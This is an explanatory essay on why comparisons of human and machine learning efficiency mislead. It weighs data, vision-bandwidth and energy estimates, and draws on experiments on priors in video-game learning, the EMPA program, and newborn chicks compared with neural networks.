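# Why human learning efficiency misleads predictions about machine competence and alignment

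## What does it mean to say that people learn faster than machines?

Sample efficiency measures how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill from a stated starting point. In the best-known comparisons, people need far fewer than machines. Writers on artificial intelligence use that difference to forecast how soon AI will be able to do most human work and how hard it will be to make such AI behave well.

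The comparison usually concerns driving, language or video games. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) reports LeCun's observation that a teenager who has never driven can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best self-driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples. In the lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but cannot learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, writes that children need many orders of magnitude less data than language models do. This "data gap" motivates research on models that learn from child-sized amounts of text, such as *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). A person can also grasp within minutes a video game that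 a program may need weeks of play to master.

Some observers infer from this that capable AI is far off. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists data efficiency among six basic problems that stand between current systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that thinks, plans and learns at a human level. Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years.

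Others infer that a much better learning algorithm exists, since the brain runs one, and that AI could become cheap once somebody finds it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that a human-level system would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and less on how fast people learn. LeCun also wants a change of method. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that large language models are not the future of the field. His alternative centres on the world model, a learner's internal model of how its surroundings respond, which it can use to test actions before taking them.

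The other conclusions concern alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend and to respect human norms. With modest instruction, children learn social norms, the shared and mostly unwritten rules about what is appropriate in a situation, such as when to whisper and whose turn it is. One camp expects AI to learn these norms as children do. The other holds that AI cannot, because it lacks social drives, the innate tendencies, such as concern for others and the wish to be liked, that steer how people learn norms. Both camps have to distinguish norm knowledge, the ability to say what people consider appropriate, from norm compliance, which means acting on that knowledge despite pressure to do otherwise.

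### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first split a huge body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model can write grammatically and reproduce many facts. Researchers disagree about whether it also acquires common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes, people and purposes that adults share and rarely state. LeCun says in his slides that it does not.

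In fine-tuning, engineers adapt the pretrained model to a purpose by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to common questions.

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries things and learns from how a reward function scores the outcomes. In animals, innate drives such as hunger and curiosity serve as the reward function. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes how the process works for language models. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, a checker picks out the good ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts. If the model has no chance of finding a correct solution, training has nothing to reinforce. According to Patel, this is why companies also pay human experts in every field to write worked examples.

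In-context learning is a different process, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt or the current session with no change to its weights, as when a user pastes the rules of an invented card game into a chat and the model plays by them at once. Patel doubts that training itself has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, yet in *More open questions* he calls models "very sample efficient in context". These judgements are compatible, because the claim that machines learn slowly can be true of training without being true of in-context learning. A model may need thousands of examples to acquire a skill in training but only one to follow a new convention in a session, though it ordinarily retains nothing of that convention after the session ends.

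### Examples, hours and computation

Learning "faster" may mean using fewer examples, less elapsed time, or less computation. These three quantities rise together for a person, because one brain works through one experience at a time, but they diverge for machines. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows by how much.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. At about ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of play. They then used reinforcement learning for 44 days, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They trained twelve agents in parallel, with one main agent for each of the game's three races and nine others trained to find weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8% of officially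 ranked human players.

How much play went into those 44 days takes some arithmetic, which Knoche worked out in a footnote to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Each of the twelve training set-ups processed about 50,000 agent steps a second and used every step twice, so about 25,000 a second were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average. Hence:

12 × 25,000 × 0.369 seconds × 44 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,300 years

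AlphaStar accumulated its playing time by running many matches at once, 16,000 for each agent, or 192,000 in all. Judging from these figures, each match advanced at a little over half its normal speed.

AlphaStar reached the top rank in less calendar time than human players ordinarily take, but it needed far more examples. How many more depends on what one counts. Bouchard credits it with 60,000 years of self-play and compares this with a player who has spent every waking hour since birth on the game. For a 35-year-old who is awake sixteen hours a day, that is about 23 years of play, so the ratio is about 2,600 to 1. Knoche's total of 13,300 years lowers it to about 570 to 1. Most of those years belong to other agents in the league; the main agent for any one race played about 1,100 of them, less than 50 times the human's 23. No real professional has practised for 23 years without a break,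 so the true ratio is larger whichever total is used. Still, the choice of total changes the ratio more than fiftyfold, and none of these ratios accounts for what either side knew at the outset.

Computation is harder to compare. Training the league occupied 384 specialised chips throughout, 32 per agent, for a total of about 46 chip-years, plus about 50,000 ordinary processor cores to run the games. Once trained, an agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card. For the human brain, there are only rough estimates. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that the brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals across synapses per second, and says a gaming card performs about as many operations. One reader objected that such cards run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way, so the same number of operations may not do the same amount of work.

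A learner can also use less of one of these quantities by using more of another. AlphaStar's learner used each stretch of play twice, and it could have used it more often. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Under the usual formulas, a bigger model does more computing per token but reaches the same error with less text. The number of examples a machine uses therefore partly reflects what its makers found cheap. Patel points out that they have little reason to economise, since they can spread the cost of one training run over billions of later sessions.

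### Why the starting point matters

Sample efficiency can only be measured relative to what the learner already knows. Suppose a learner has to discover which of 1,048,576 equally likely rules governs a game, and each example eliminates half of the remaining rules. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the learner needs 20 examples to identify the rule. A second learner uses the same procedure but already knows enough about similar games to discard all but 8 of the rules. Since 8 is 2³, this learner needs only 3 examples. (With N equally likely rules, the number is log₂ N.) Somebody who watched only the lessons would judge the second learner almost seven times as efficient, and might attribute the difference to a better algorithm even though it comes entirely from prior knowledge.

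The two learners differ in their priors, meaning what each already assumes or knows about the world before it meets the task. Here the prior replaces 17 examples, and the information in it must have a source. The learner may have seen 17 equally informative examples earlier in life, in which case it has used 20 in all, as many as the other learner. Or evolution or a programmer may have built the knowledge in. A prior can also be wrong. If the true rule is not among the 8 rules the prior allows, three examples will leave the learner with a false rule or none, and more examples will not lead it to the true one.

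Vinyals and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on AlphaStar itself. In a reduced version of the training, with one map and a fixed limit on the amount of play, they varied how much the system used human games. With no human data, reinforcement learning produced an agent rated 149. Starting from a network that had already learned to imitate people produced one rated 1,020. By the paper's rating formula, the second agent would beat the first in about nine games out of ten. Also using human data during the reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1,540.

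*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation involved. Skill alone is not an adequate measure, because a designer can produce any level of it with enough data or built-in knowledge. To compare two systems under this definition, one gives them similar prior knowledge and a similar amount of practice, on tasks they were not told about in advance, and sees which becomes more skilled. The familiar comparisons of people and machines in driving, language and games do not meet these conditions.

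The starting point may not explain everything. Each thing a learner learns changes its starting point, so learning might be expected to speed up. Frank compared how vocabulary grew in children and language models relative to the amount of language they had received. Children's word learning accelerated across early childhood, but the models' did not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. Since models can also build on what they have learned, the difference seems to lie in how children and models use their input. Frank offers this difference as a possible explanation for the data gap.

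The question of starting points was already central in 2016, when Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued for human-like learning in machines in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (journal version 2017). One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A reinforcement-learning program practised for about 924 hours and a professional gamer for roughly 2, yet the program did less than a tenth as well. Later programs overtook the professional, but one of the best still reached only 8% of the human score after 100 hours. Two of the researchers watched an expert on video for two minutes and matched the professional within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since people bring years of related experience to a new game and the program starts from scratch. Lake and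 colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines should not have to either. They wanted machines to have causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and the ability to learn how to learn. They left open how much of this is innate in people. Some other researchers hoped that ordinary networks would acquire an equivalent start from enough data and computing power. Lake and colleagues thought this worth exploring further but were not sure it was realistic.

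## How large is the gap when both sides' experience is counted the same way?

When we count a person's whole upbringing and not only the hours of practice, the size of the gap depends heavily on the unit. A frontier language model (one of the most capable of its day) takes in between 75,000 and a million times as many words as a person does growing up. But a twelve-year-old has taken in more bits through the eyes than the model's training text contains.

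### Words heard and read

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, and puts the total from birth to adulthood at about 200 million tokens. The arithmetic roughly holds. Eighteen years at 14 waking hours a day make about 92,000 hours, which at 2,000 words an hour gives 184 million words, or 245 million tokens. Patel compares his 200 million with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a frontier model. If that means 20 trillion at the low end and 200 trillion at the high end, the ratios are:

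20 trillion ÷ 200 million = 100,000

200 trillion ÷ 200 million = 1,000,000

Patel describes the difference as close to a millionfold, the top of his range. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall nearer the bottom of that range. Knoche lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by 200 million gives ratios of 74,000 to 200,000.

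The figure of 2,000 words an hour is an assumption, but it can be checked against measurements. In recordings from the homes of English-speaking children under five, averages range from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. For the largest set of recordings, 329 families in the Denver area put a small recorder in a pocket of the child's clothing for whole days, and software counted the adult words spoken clearly nearby. The average was about 13,000 words in twelve hours, or 4.7 million a year. The software could not distinguish speech addressed to the child from speech the child overheard, and it did not count speech from television or other children.

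These recordings are also the basis for the word limit in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) draws a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from them, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a higher figure, about a million words a month, as a soft upper bound for an American child. At that rate, a child would reach 144 million words by age 12.

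Estimates of how many words a twelve-year-old has taken in thus differ sixfold, but that difference is small compared with the gap between people and language models. The largest corpus on Knoche's list, 40 trillion tokens or about 30 trillion words, is 200,000 times the highest estimate and 1.25 million times the lowest. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Knoche's main text gives "roughly four", but the corpora in his appendix imply at least five. Even BERT, a small model by present standards, trained on over 3 billion words, more than a person takes in over a lifetime.

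Word counts also depend on how repetition is treated. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the current BabyLM rule allows 100 million words of text but a billion words of exposure, so a model may go through that text ten times. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that most models in this line of research make between 3 and 10 passes, whereas an infant hears each utterance once. A model described as trained on 100 million words may therefore have processed ten times as many words as the child it is meant to match.

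Children may also repeat things by going over them in memory, but Byrnes, commenting on Knoche's post, does not think this should count as extra data. Someone replaying yesterday's conversation pays little attention to what is happening around them, so the replay takes the place of new input.

Even equal word counts would leave out much of the difference in experience. A child often hears "cup" while seeing or holding one, whereas a text-only model gets only the surrounding words. The texts also differ. Only about 40% of the first BabyLM collection came from sources made for children or suited to them, because fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children were available. The totals for open models count pretraining text but omit the many attempts a model makes at each task during reinforcement learning.

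### What reaches the eyes

LeCun rejects the count of words altogether, on the ground that most human knowledge is non-verbal. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he estimates how much data reaches a child's brain through the optic nerves in the first four years:

2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By LeCun's figures, a child has taken in 1.15 petabytes of data, or 1,150 terabytes, by age four. He assumes a language model is trained on 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, which is 20 terabytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text, but the child takes in more than 50 times as much data and passes the model's total after about 300 hours awake.

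Knoche redid the sum with a lower rate for each fibre, a longer childhood and a larger body of text.

| | LeCun, to age 4 | Knoche, to age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Optic-nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million, counted as 1.2 million because the two eyes' views overlap |
| Data per fibre | 10 bytes (80 bits) a second | about 10 bits a second |
| Time awake | 16,000 hours | about 56,000 hours |
| Visual data | 1,150 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |
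| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
| Size of the text | 20 terabytes as stored | 80 terabytes as stored; about 20 after compression |
| Visual data ÷ text | about 57 | about 4 as stored; about 15 after compression |

The rate per fibre makes the most difference. Knoche's figure is based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas, which researchers used to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million output cells. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of what LeCun assumed. The estimate depends on human cells behaving like a guinea pig's and on fibres carrying roughly independent signals. If neighbouring fibres largely duplicate one another, the true total is lower.

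Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so Knoche counts only a fifth of the second eye's input as new information. This lowers the estimate by another two fifths.

The choice of age works the other way, because a child keeps accumulating visual data and there is no obvious age at which to stop counting. With Knoche's rates and LeCun's 16,000 hours, a four-year-old has received about 86 terabytes, almost exactly the size of the 40-trillion-token corpus. The factor of 4 at age 12 comes from counting eight more years.

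The size of the text also depends on how it is measured. Two bytes per token is a storage convention, and ordinary text compresses well because much of it is predictable. Knoche assumes one bit of real information per character and four characters per token, which shrinks 80 terabytes to 20 and raises the child's lead from 4 to 15. But this compresses the text much more thoroughly than the visual data. The retina compresses its signal somewhat before it enters the optic nerve, but the signal still changes little from one moment to the next. Knoche acknowledges that he has not removed this longer-term redundancy, so the factor of 15 probably overstates the child's lead in information.

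LeCun has since lowered his claim from a fiftyfold lead for the child to rough equality. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports him arguing in 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a child takes in about the same amount through vision by age four. Assuming one byte per fibre per second instead of ten would give this total for the child.

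### Bits, tokens and useful information

Patel also counts sensory experience, but in tokens, and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. On that count, the machine has still taken in 100 to 10,000 times as much. Knoche, by contrast, thinks a child's non-text experience plausibly matches or exceeds the training data of frontier models when counted in the kind of tokens that a multimodal model uses (one that processes images or sound as well as text).

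The two estimates imply very different numbers of tokens per second of experience. To reach 40 trillion tokens by age 12, a child would need to take in about 200,000 tokens every waking second. If a model represented each image with 1,000 tokens, that would be 200 images a second. Patel's totals imply only about 60 to 600 tokens a second, or less than one such image. Estimates in bits also disagree. A reader of Knoche's post used a published figure of a billion bits a second for all the senses together, about eighty times Knoche's rate for vision.

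The number of bits the optic nerve carries is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from them, because many are repetitive, so measuring that number better would not settle how large the gap is. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives millions of bits and learns almost nothing after the first glance. LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but regards this as an advantage. In his view, as Le (2025) summarises it in *Model Distillation*, self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A self-supervised system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, as a language model predicts the next token, and this works only where the parts are related. For example, a ball that rolls behind a chair usually comes out on the other side, and a learner that sees this often enough can pick up that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

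Other bits teach a learner nothing because they are unpredictable. When someone drops a bottle, for example, nobody can predict where each droplet will land, even though the fall itself is predictable. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that a system should find a representation of the scene that omits such details and make its predictions in that representation. This weakens his argument from volume, since his own method would discard many of the bytes he counts. The argument that children learn about the physical world by seeing it still holds, but it doesn't depend on a particular number of petabytes.

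Text has already been filtered in this way, because writers choose what is worth mentioning. Children also do some filtering. Another reader of Knoche's post pointed out that people can look for information they lack and get corrected on the mistakes they actually make, while a model in pretraining mostly learns from text that others produced. A bit of a child's experience may therefore teach more or less than a bit of a model's training data, and no one knows how to convert between the two.

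### Blind and deafblind people

Patel and Byrnes both observe that people who have never seen are not at a severe disadvantage in general intelligence. They should be if the large amount of visual data sighted people take in explained why people need so few words and so little practice. Byrnes writes that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as smart and competent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Neither cites studies, though the general observation is familiar.

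How strongly this counts against LeCun depends on how much data the other senses supply. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. By Knoche's total, a blind twelve-year-old would then have received at most about 3 terabytes, and a deafblind one at most about 1.5, roughly a fiftieth of the 80-terabyte text corpus. Without these senses, the child would have much less data than the machine instead of more, but would not be correspondingly less intelligent.

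LeCun answers that blind children get their data through touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the total. If so, a blind child would still receive about 300 terabytes, and the objection would be much weaker. So far, the dispute rests on a half-remembered percentage and Knoche's guess.

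The objection does show that sight is not necessary for general intelligence, and anyone who credits human learning to the sheer volume of visual data has to explain why removing nearly all of it does so little harm. But people may still need a long period of experience. A deafblind child still handles objects, moves about, and learns language from people who sign or spell into the hand. None of these totals includes what evolution supplied before birth.

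Byrnes has another objection, which applies to sighted children too. Knoche's ratios compare everything a child sees with only the text a model trains on, but many frontier models also train on images. The omission could be large, since 80 million one-megabyte images would take up as much storage as the whole 80-terabyte text corpus.

### Energy

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, compared humans and AI by energy rather than data. He was answering a question about AI's energy demands at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He mentioned 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time.

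The human side is easy to estimate. A diet of a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies about 100 watts. Over 20 years:

100 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 17.5 million watt-hours, or 17.5 megawatt-hours

This energy estimate is slightly high, since small children eat less. It includes the whole body's energy use, about a fifth of which goes to the brain. It leaves out the energy used to grow the food, heat the home and run the school.

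Training a large model takes far more energy. Patel speaks of companies putting gigawatts into training at a time, and one gigawatt supplies 17.5 megawatt-hours, the food energy for one person from birth to age 20, in 63 seconds. A hypothetical run that drew a tenth of a gigawatt for 100 days would use 240,000 megawatt-hours, enough to match the food energy of about 13,700 people over the same 20 years of life. That total excludes failed runs, smaller experiments and chip manufacturing.

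Still, 13,700 upbringings produce 13,700 people, whereas a company can run many copies of one trained model at once. If the copies did the work of more than 13,700 people, training the model in this example would have taken less energy per worker than raising the people did.

Altman went further and included the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived in what it takes to produce a human being today. But a language model learns from what some of those people wrote, so if their lives count toward the human total, they should count toward the model's too.

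He thinks it is fairer to leave training aside and compare the energy that a person and a trained model each use to answer a question. He said AI has "probably" already caught up on that measure. In June 2025 he had put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a person running at 100 watts uses in about 12 seconds. By these figures, ChatGPT uses less energy than a person on any ordinary question that takes the person more than about 12 seconds to answer. But his figure predates GPT-5 and its successors, and the energy per query varies with the task. Creating an image, for example, can use a different amount of energy from writing a short answer.

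## What do people already know when they begin a new task?

An adult who tries an unfamiliar video game already knows that solid things block the way, unsupported things fall, a key probably opens something and spikes hurt. Researchers can measure how much this common sense helps by redrawing the screen or changing the rules so that players can't rely on it, then timing how much longer they take.

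In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) measured how fast people learn with all their prior knowledge intact. They gave each of 127 people one of four Atari games that was new to them, and told them only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. They compared people's scores with those of a double deep Q-network (DDQN) after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. A DDQN is a reinforcement-learning program that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action.

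People did better than random play within a minute. Within a few minutes they passed the network's 46-hour and 115-hour scores in all four games. In three games they reached, within their 15 minutes, the level of a professional tester who had practised for two hours. They also beat the network's best score in Frostbite (the igloo-building game) and Venture, but the network eventually did better than people in Amidar and Stargunner. The researchers had deliberately picked two games of each kind. They call the comparison with the network's first 115 hours unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn to see.

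Researchers varied how people started the video game Frostbite. One group saw the birds, fish, crabs and clams only as blurred blobs, another read the instruction manual first, and a third watched a video of a competent player for a minute and a half. The average first-game score was 356 under normal conditions, 417 with the blobs, 1,144 after the video and 1,848 after the manual. People playing under normal conditions needed about five minutes of practice to reach 1,000 points.

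Tsividis and colleagues infer that knowledge of particular things, such as birds, helps people very little in learning Frostbite. Birds in the game push the player around, which real birds can't do, so recognising one is of little use. The researchers credit broader assumptions that the world consists of lasting objects, that objects are worth investigating, and that one can work out how they behave and plan accordingly. But the water, ice floes and igloos were still recognisable after blurring, and first-game scores varied so widely that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

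### Hiding what players rely on

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, hid much more from players. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and carries it to a door. They also made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version for up to 30 minutes, and they were told nothing about the goal.

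Several versions concealed affordances, the actions that a thing's appearance invites, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning hidden: objects and ladders appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed: for example, coins and ice creams stand for the creature and spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
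| Meaning and objects hidden: the plain blocks sit among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances hidden: empty space looks much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Affordances and similarity hidden: in addition, no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 | higher than original | higher than original |
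| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 | higher than original | higher than original |
| Meaning, objects, affordances and similarity all hidden | about 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game took the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. Players of the original had worked out from the pictures what they were supposed to do, although nobody had told them.

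Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, matter more than specific ones about keys or spikes. The completion times support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because the version of the game that hid objects also hid their meaning. Hiding meaning alone added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding objects as well added another 3.4. However, hiding meaning multiplied the time by 2.4, while hiding objects then multiplied it by only 1.8. Both kinds of prior clearly help, but which one appears to matter more depends on whether one compares added minutes or ratios.

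With all four visual cues hidden, people took about eleven times as long as in the original game, and their movements looked almost random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average time covers only those who finished, it understates the difficulty. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The redrawn screens might simply have been harder to look at. To check, the researchers tested a program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for any program they had. A curiosity bonus in its reward function encouraged it to explore even though the game gave no reward until the end. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the program, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same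 filters to every part of the image and so tends to treat similar-looking things alike. Even this supposedly blank learner therefore had a prior. The reported figures average five successful runs per version and exclude any that failed.

Forty people finished a small game of this kind in about 3,000 inputs, and another forty needed about 6,500 after the researchers replaced the pictures with meaningless textures. The program took about 4 million inputs in both versions, so changing the pictures cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

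People probably kept a large advantage over the program even in the hardest timed version of the full game. At the same rate of about 3,000 inputs a minute, 20 minutes comes to about 60,000 inputs, roughly a sixty-fifth of what the program needed for an easier game. We cannot tell from the experiment whether this remaining advantage comes from a better way of learning or from the many priors that the players kept. Things still fell downwards, and the left arrow still moved the player left. People also knew that games have goals and that moving upwards often means progress, and they could see, remember and reason as adults do. The researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in an even harder version. They found it extremely difficult themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times, but they give no times for it.

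Prior expectations can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random came across hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Giving a program the same knowledge

In the reverse experiment, researchers build such knowledge into a machine. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). EMPA starts with the assumptions that a game contains several kinds of object and that objects of the same kind behave alike. Some may move by themselves, chase or flee. Otherwise, things change only through contact, and the same contact always has the same effect. EMPA has a list of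 fourteen possible effects, such as destroying, collecting or teleporting an object. It also assumes that a player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero.

What it has to learn is which of these possibilities hold in a particular game. It scores each candidate set of rules, θ, by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here *s* is what has happened on the screen and *a* is what the player did. The left side is the probability of the rules given that evidence. On the right, p(s | θ, a) is how probable the events would be if the rules were true, and p(θ) is how probable the rules seemed beforehand. EMPA treats all candidate sets of rules as equally probable beforehand, so the ones that best predict the events end up most probable.

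With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ candidates, or about 2¹²⁵. If each observation eliminated half of them, 125 observations would be enough to find the right one. Real observations don't divide the candidates so evenly, but this shows why a few hundred moves might be enough for a learner that starts with the right list of candidates. EMPA also chooses what to observe, by planning ways to bring together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch. Once it knows the rules, it uses them to simulate possible moves and find a way to win.

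The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Both people and programs saw plain blocks of colour, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. To measure learning efficiency, the researchers multiplied the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who finishes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

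In Bait, a game in which the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN took about 250,000 steps to finish two levels and had not finished the other three after a million. Across all 90 games, EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 and did better than people on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It also ran into deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA typically needed a handful of encounters.

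Dubey's experiment shows that people slow down sharply when they cannot use their priors, and EMPA shows that a program with similar priors can learn such games about as fast as people do. Together they make it likely that prior knowledge explains much of human speed in new games, and that explaining this speed requires no undiscovered general-purpose learning algorithm. They don't show that knowledge is enough by itself, because EMPA also explores and plans differently from DDQN. Knowing that objects matter helps a player little if it doesn't go and touch them, and EMPA failed badly on many games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with largely random moves.

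EMPA isn't deep learning, and one can object that its programmers solved the hard part of the problem for it. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to learn to see. It also described its candidate rules in the language the games were written in, so the true rules were very likely among them. Tsividis and colleagues accept that the approach might work less well where a program's assumptions don't fit its environment as closely. They also expect that systems with less built-in structure could match it.

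The objection counts more against EMPA as a way to build general AI than as evidence about people, because that evidence only has to show that knowledge of this kind could produce human speed. Such speed also doesn't require hand-written rules. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reason to Play* that off-the-shelf reasoning models, which are deep networks, take about as many steps as people to win a level of such games for the first time, though nobody knows exactly what priors the models bring from pretraining.

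### Infants and newborn chicks

Many psychologists trace people's most general assumptions to core knowledge, a small set of early and possibly innate systems for reasoning about objects, agents and their goals. In studies that Dubey and colleagues review, infants only two months old expect an object to move as one connected, bounded whole. Between three and five months, infants begin to sort things by similarity. They become quick and accurate at recognising individual objects at 18 to 24 months, and cannot tell the difference between a cliff and a step they can walk down until about 18 months. Dubey and colleagues note that this order roughly matches their ranking of the priors by importance. The match is suggestive at best, because the ranking depends heavily on how one compares the times.

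A two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things, so an ability that appears early may still be learned. Animals can provide stronger evidence of innate abilities because researchers can control their experience. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any, and deer mice that dig their own species' typical burrow even when foster mothers of another species raise them. Mice also react defensively to a shape that looms over them, so recognizing at least one visual sign of danger seems to need little or no learning.

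Newborn chicks allow a direct comparison with neural networks, because chicks can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see. In an experiment by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, then each lived alone for a week in a chamber with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, Wood showed each chick this object beside an unfamiliar one, from the original angle and eleven new ones, and measured which object the chick stayed near. The chicks recognised their object from every angle. Simple picture matching doesn't explain this result, because a new view of the familiar object could differ more from what a chick had seen than a view of the unfamiliar object did.

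People who think the basis of vision is innate have argued that newborns see too few things, and too unrepresentative a sample, to learn to recognise objects from new angles through experience alone. To test this, Pandey, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine for *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024). They recorded what a moving animal might see there and used only those images to train networks that started with random weights. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. The networks that learned from the order of the images also succeeded and failed at similar angles to the chicks.

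Convolutional networks' built-in assumptions about images might have given them an advantage. But Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, obtained a similar result with transformers, which assume much less about how images are laid out. Their main model learned to give similar internal descriptions to views that came within 300 milliseconds of each other. Every version did about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest did worse than the others. The training set was 80,000 images at ten a second, or a little over two hours of footage. The model went through it 100 times, for a total of 222 hours, somewhat more than the 168 hours in a chick's first week.

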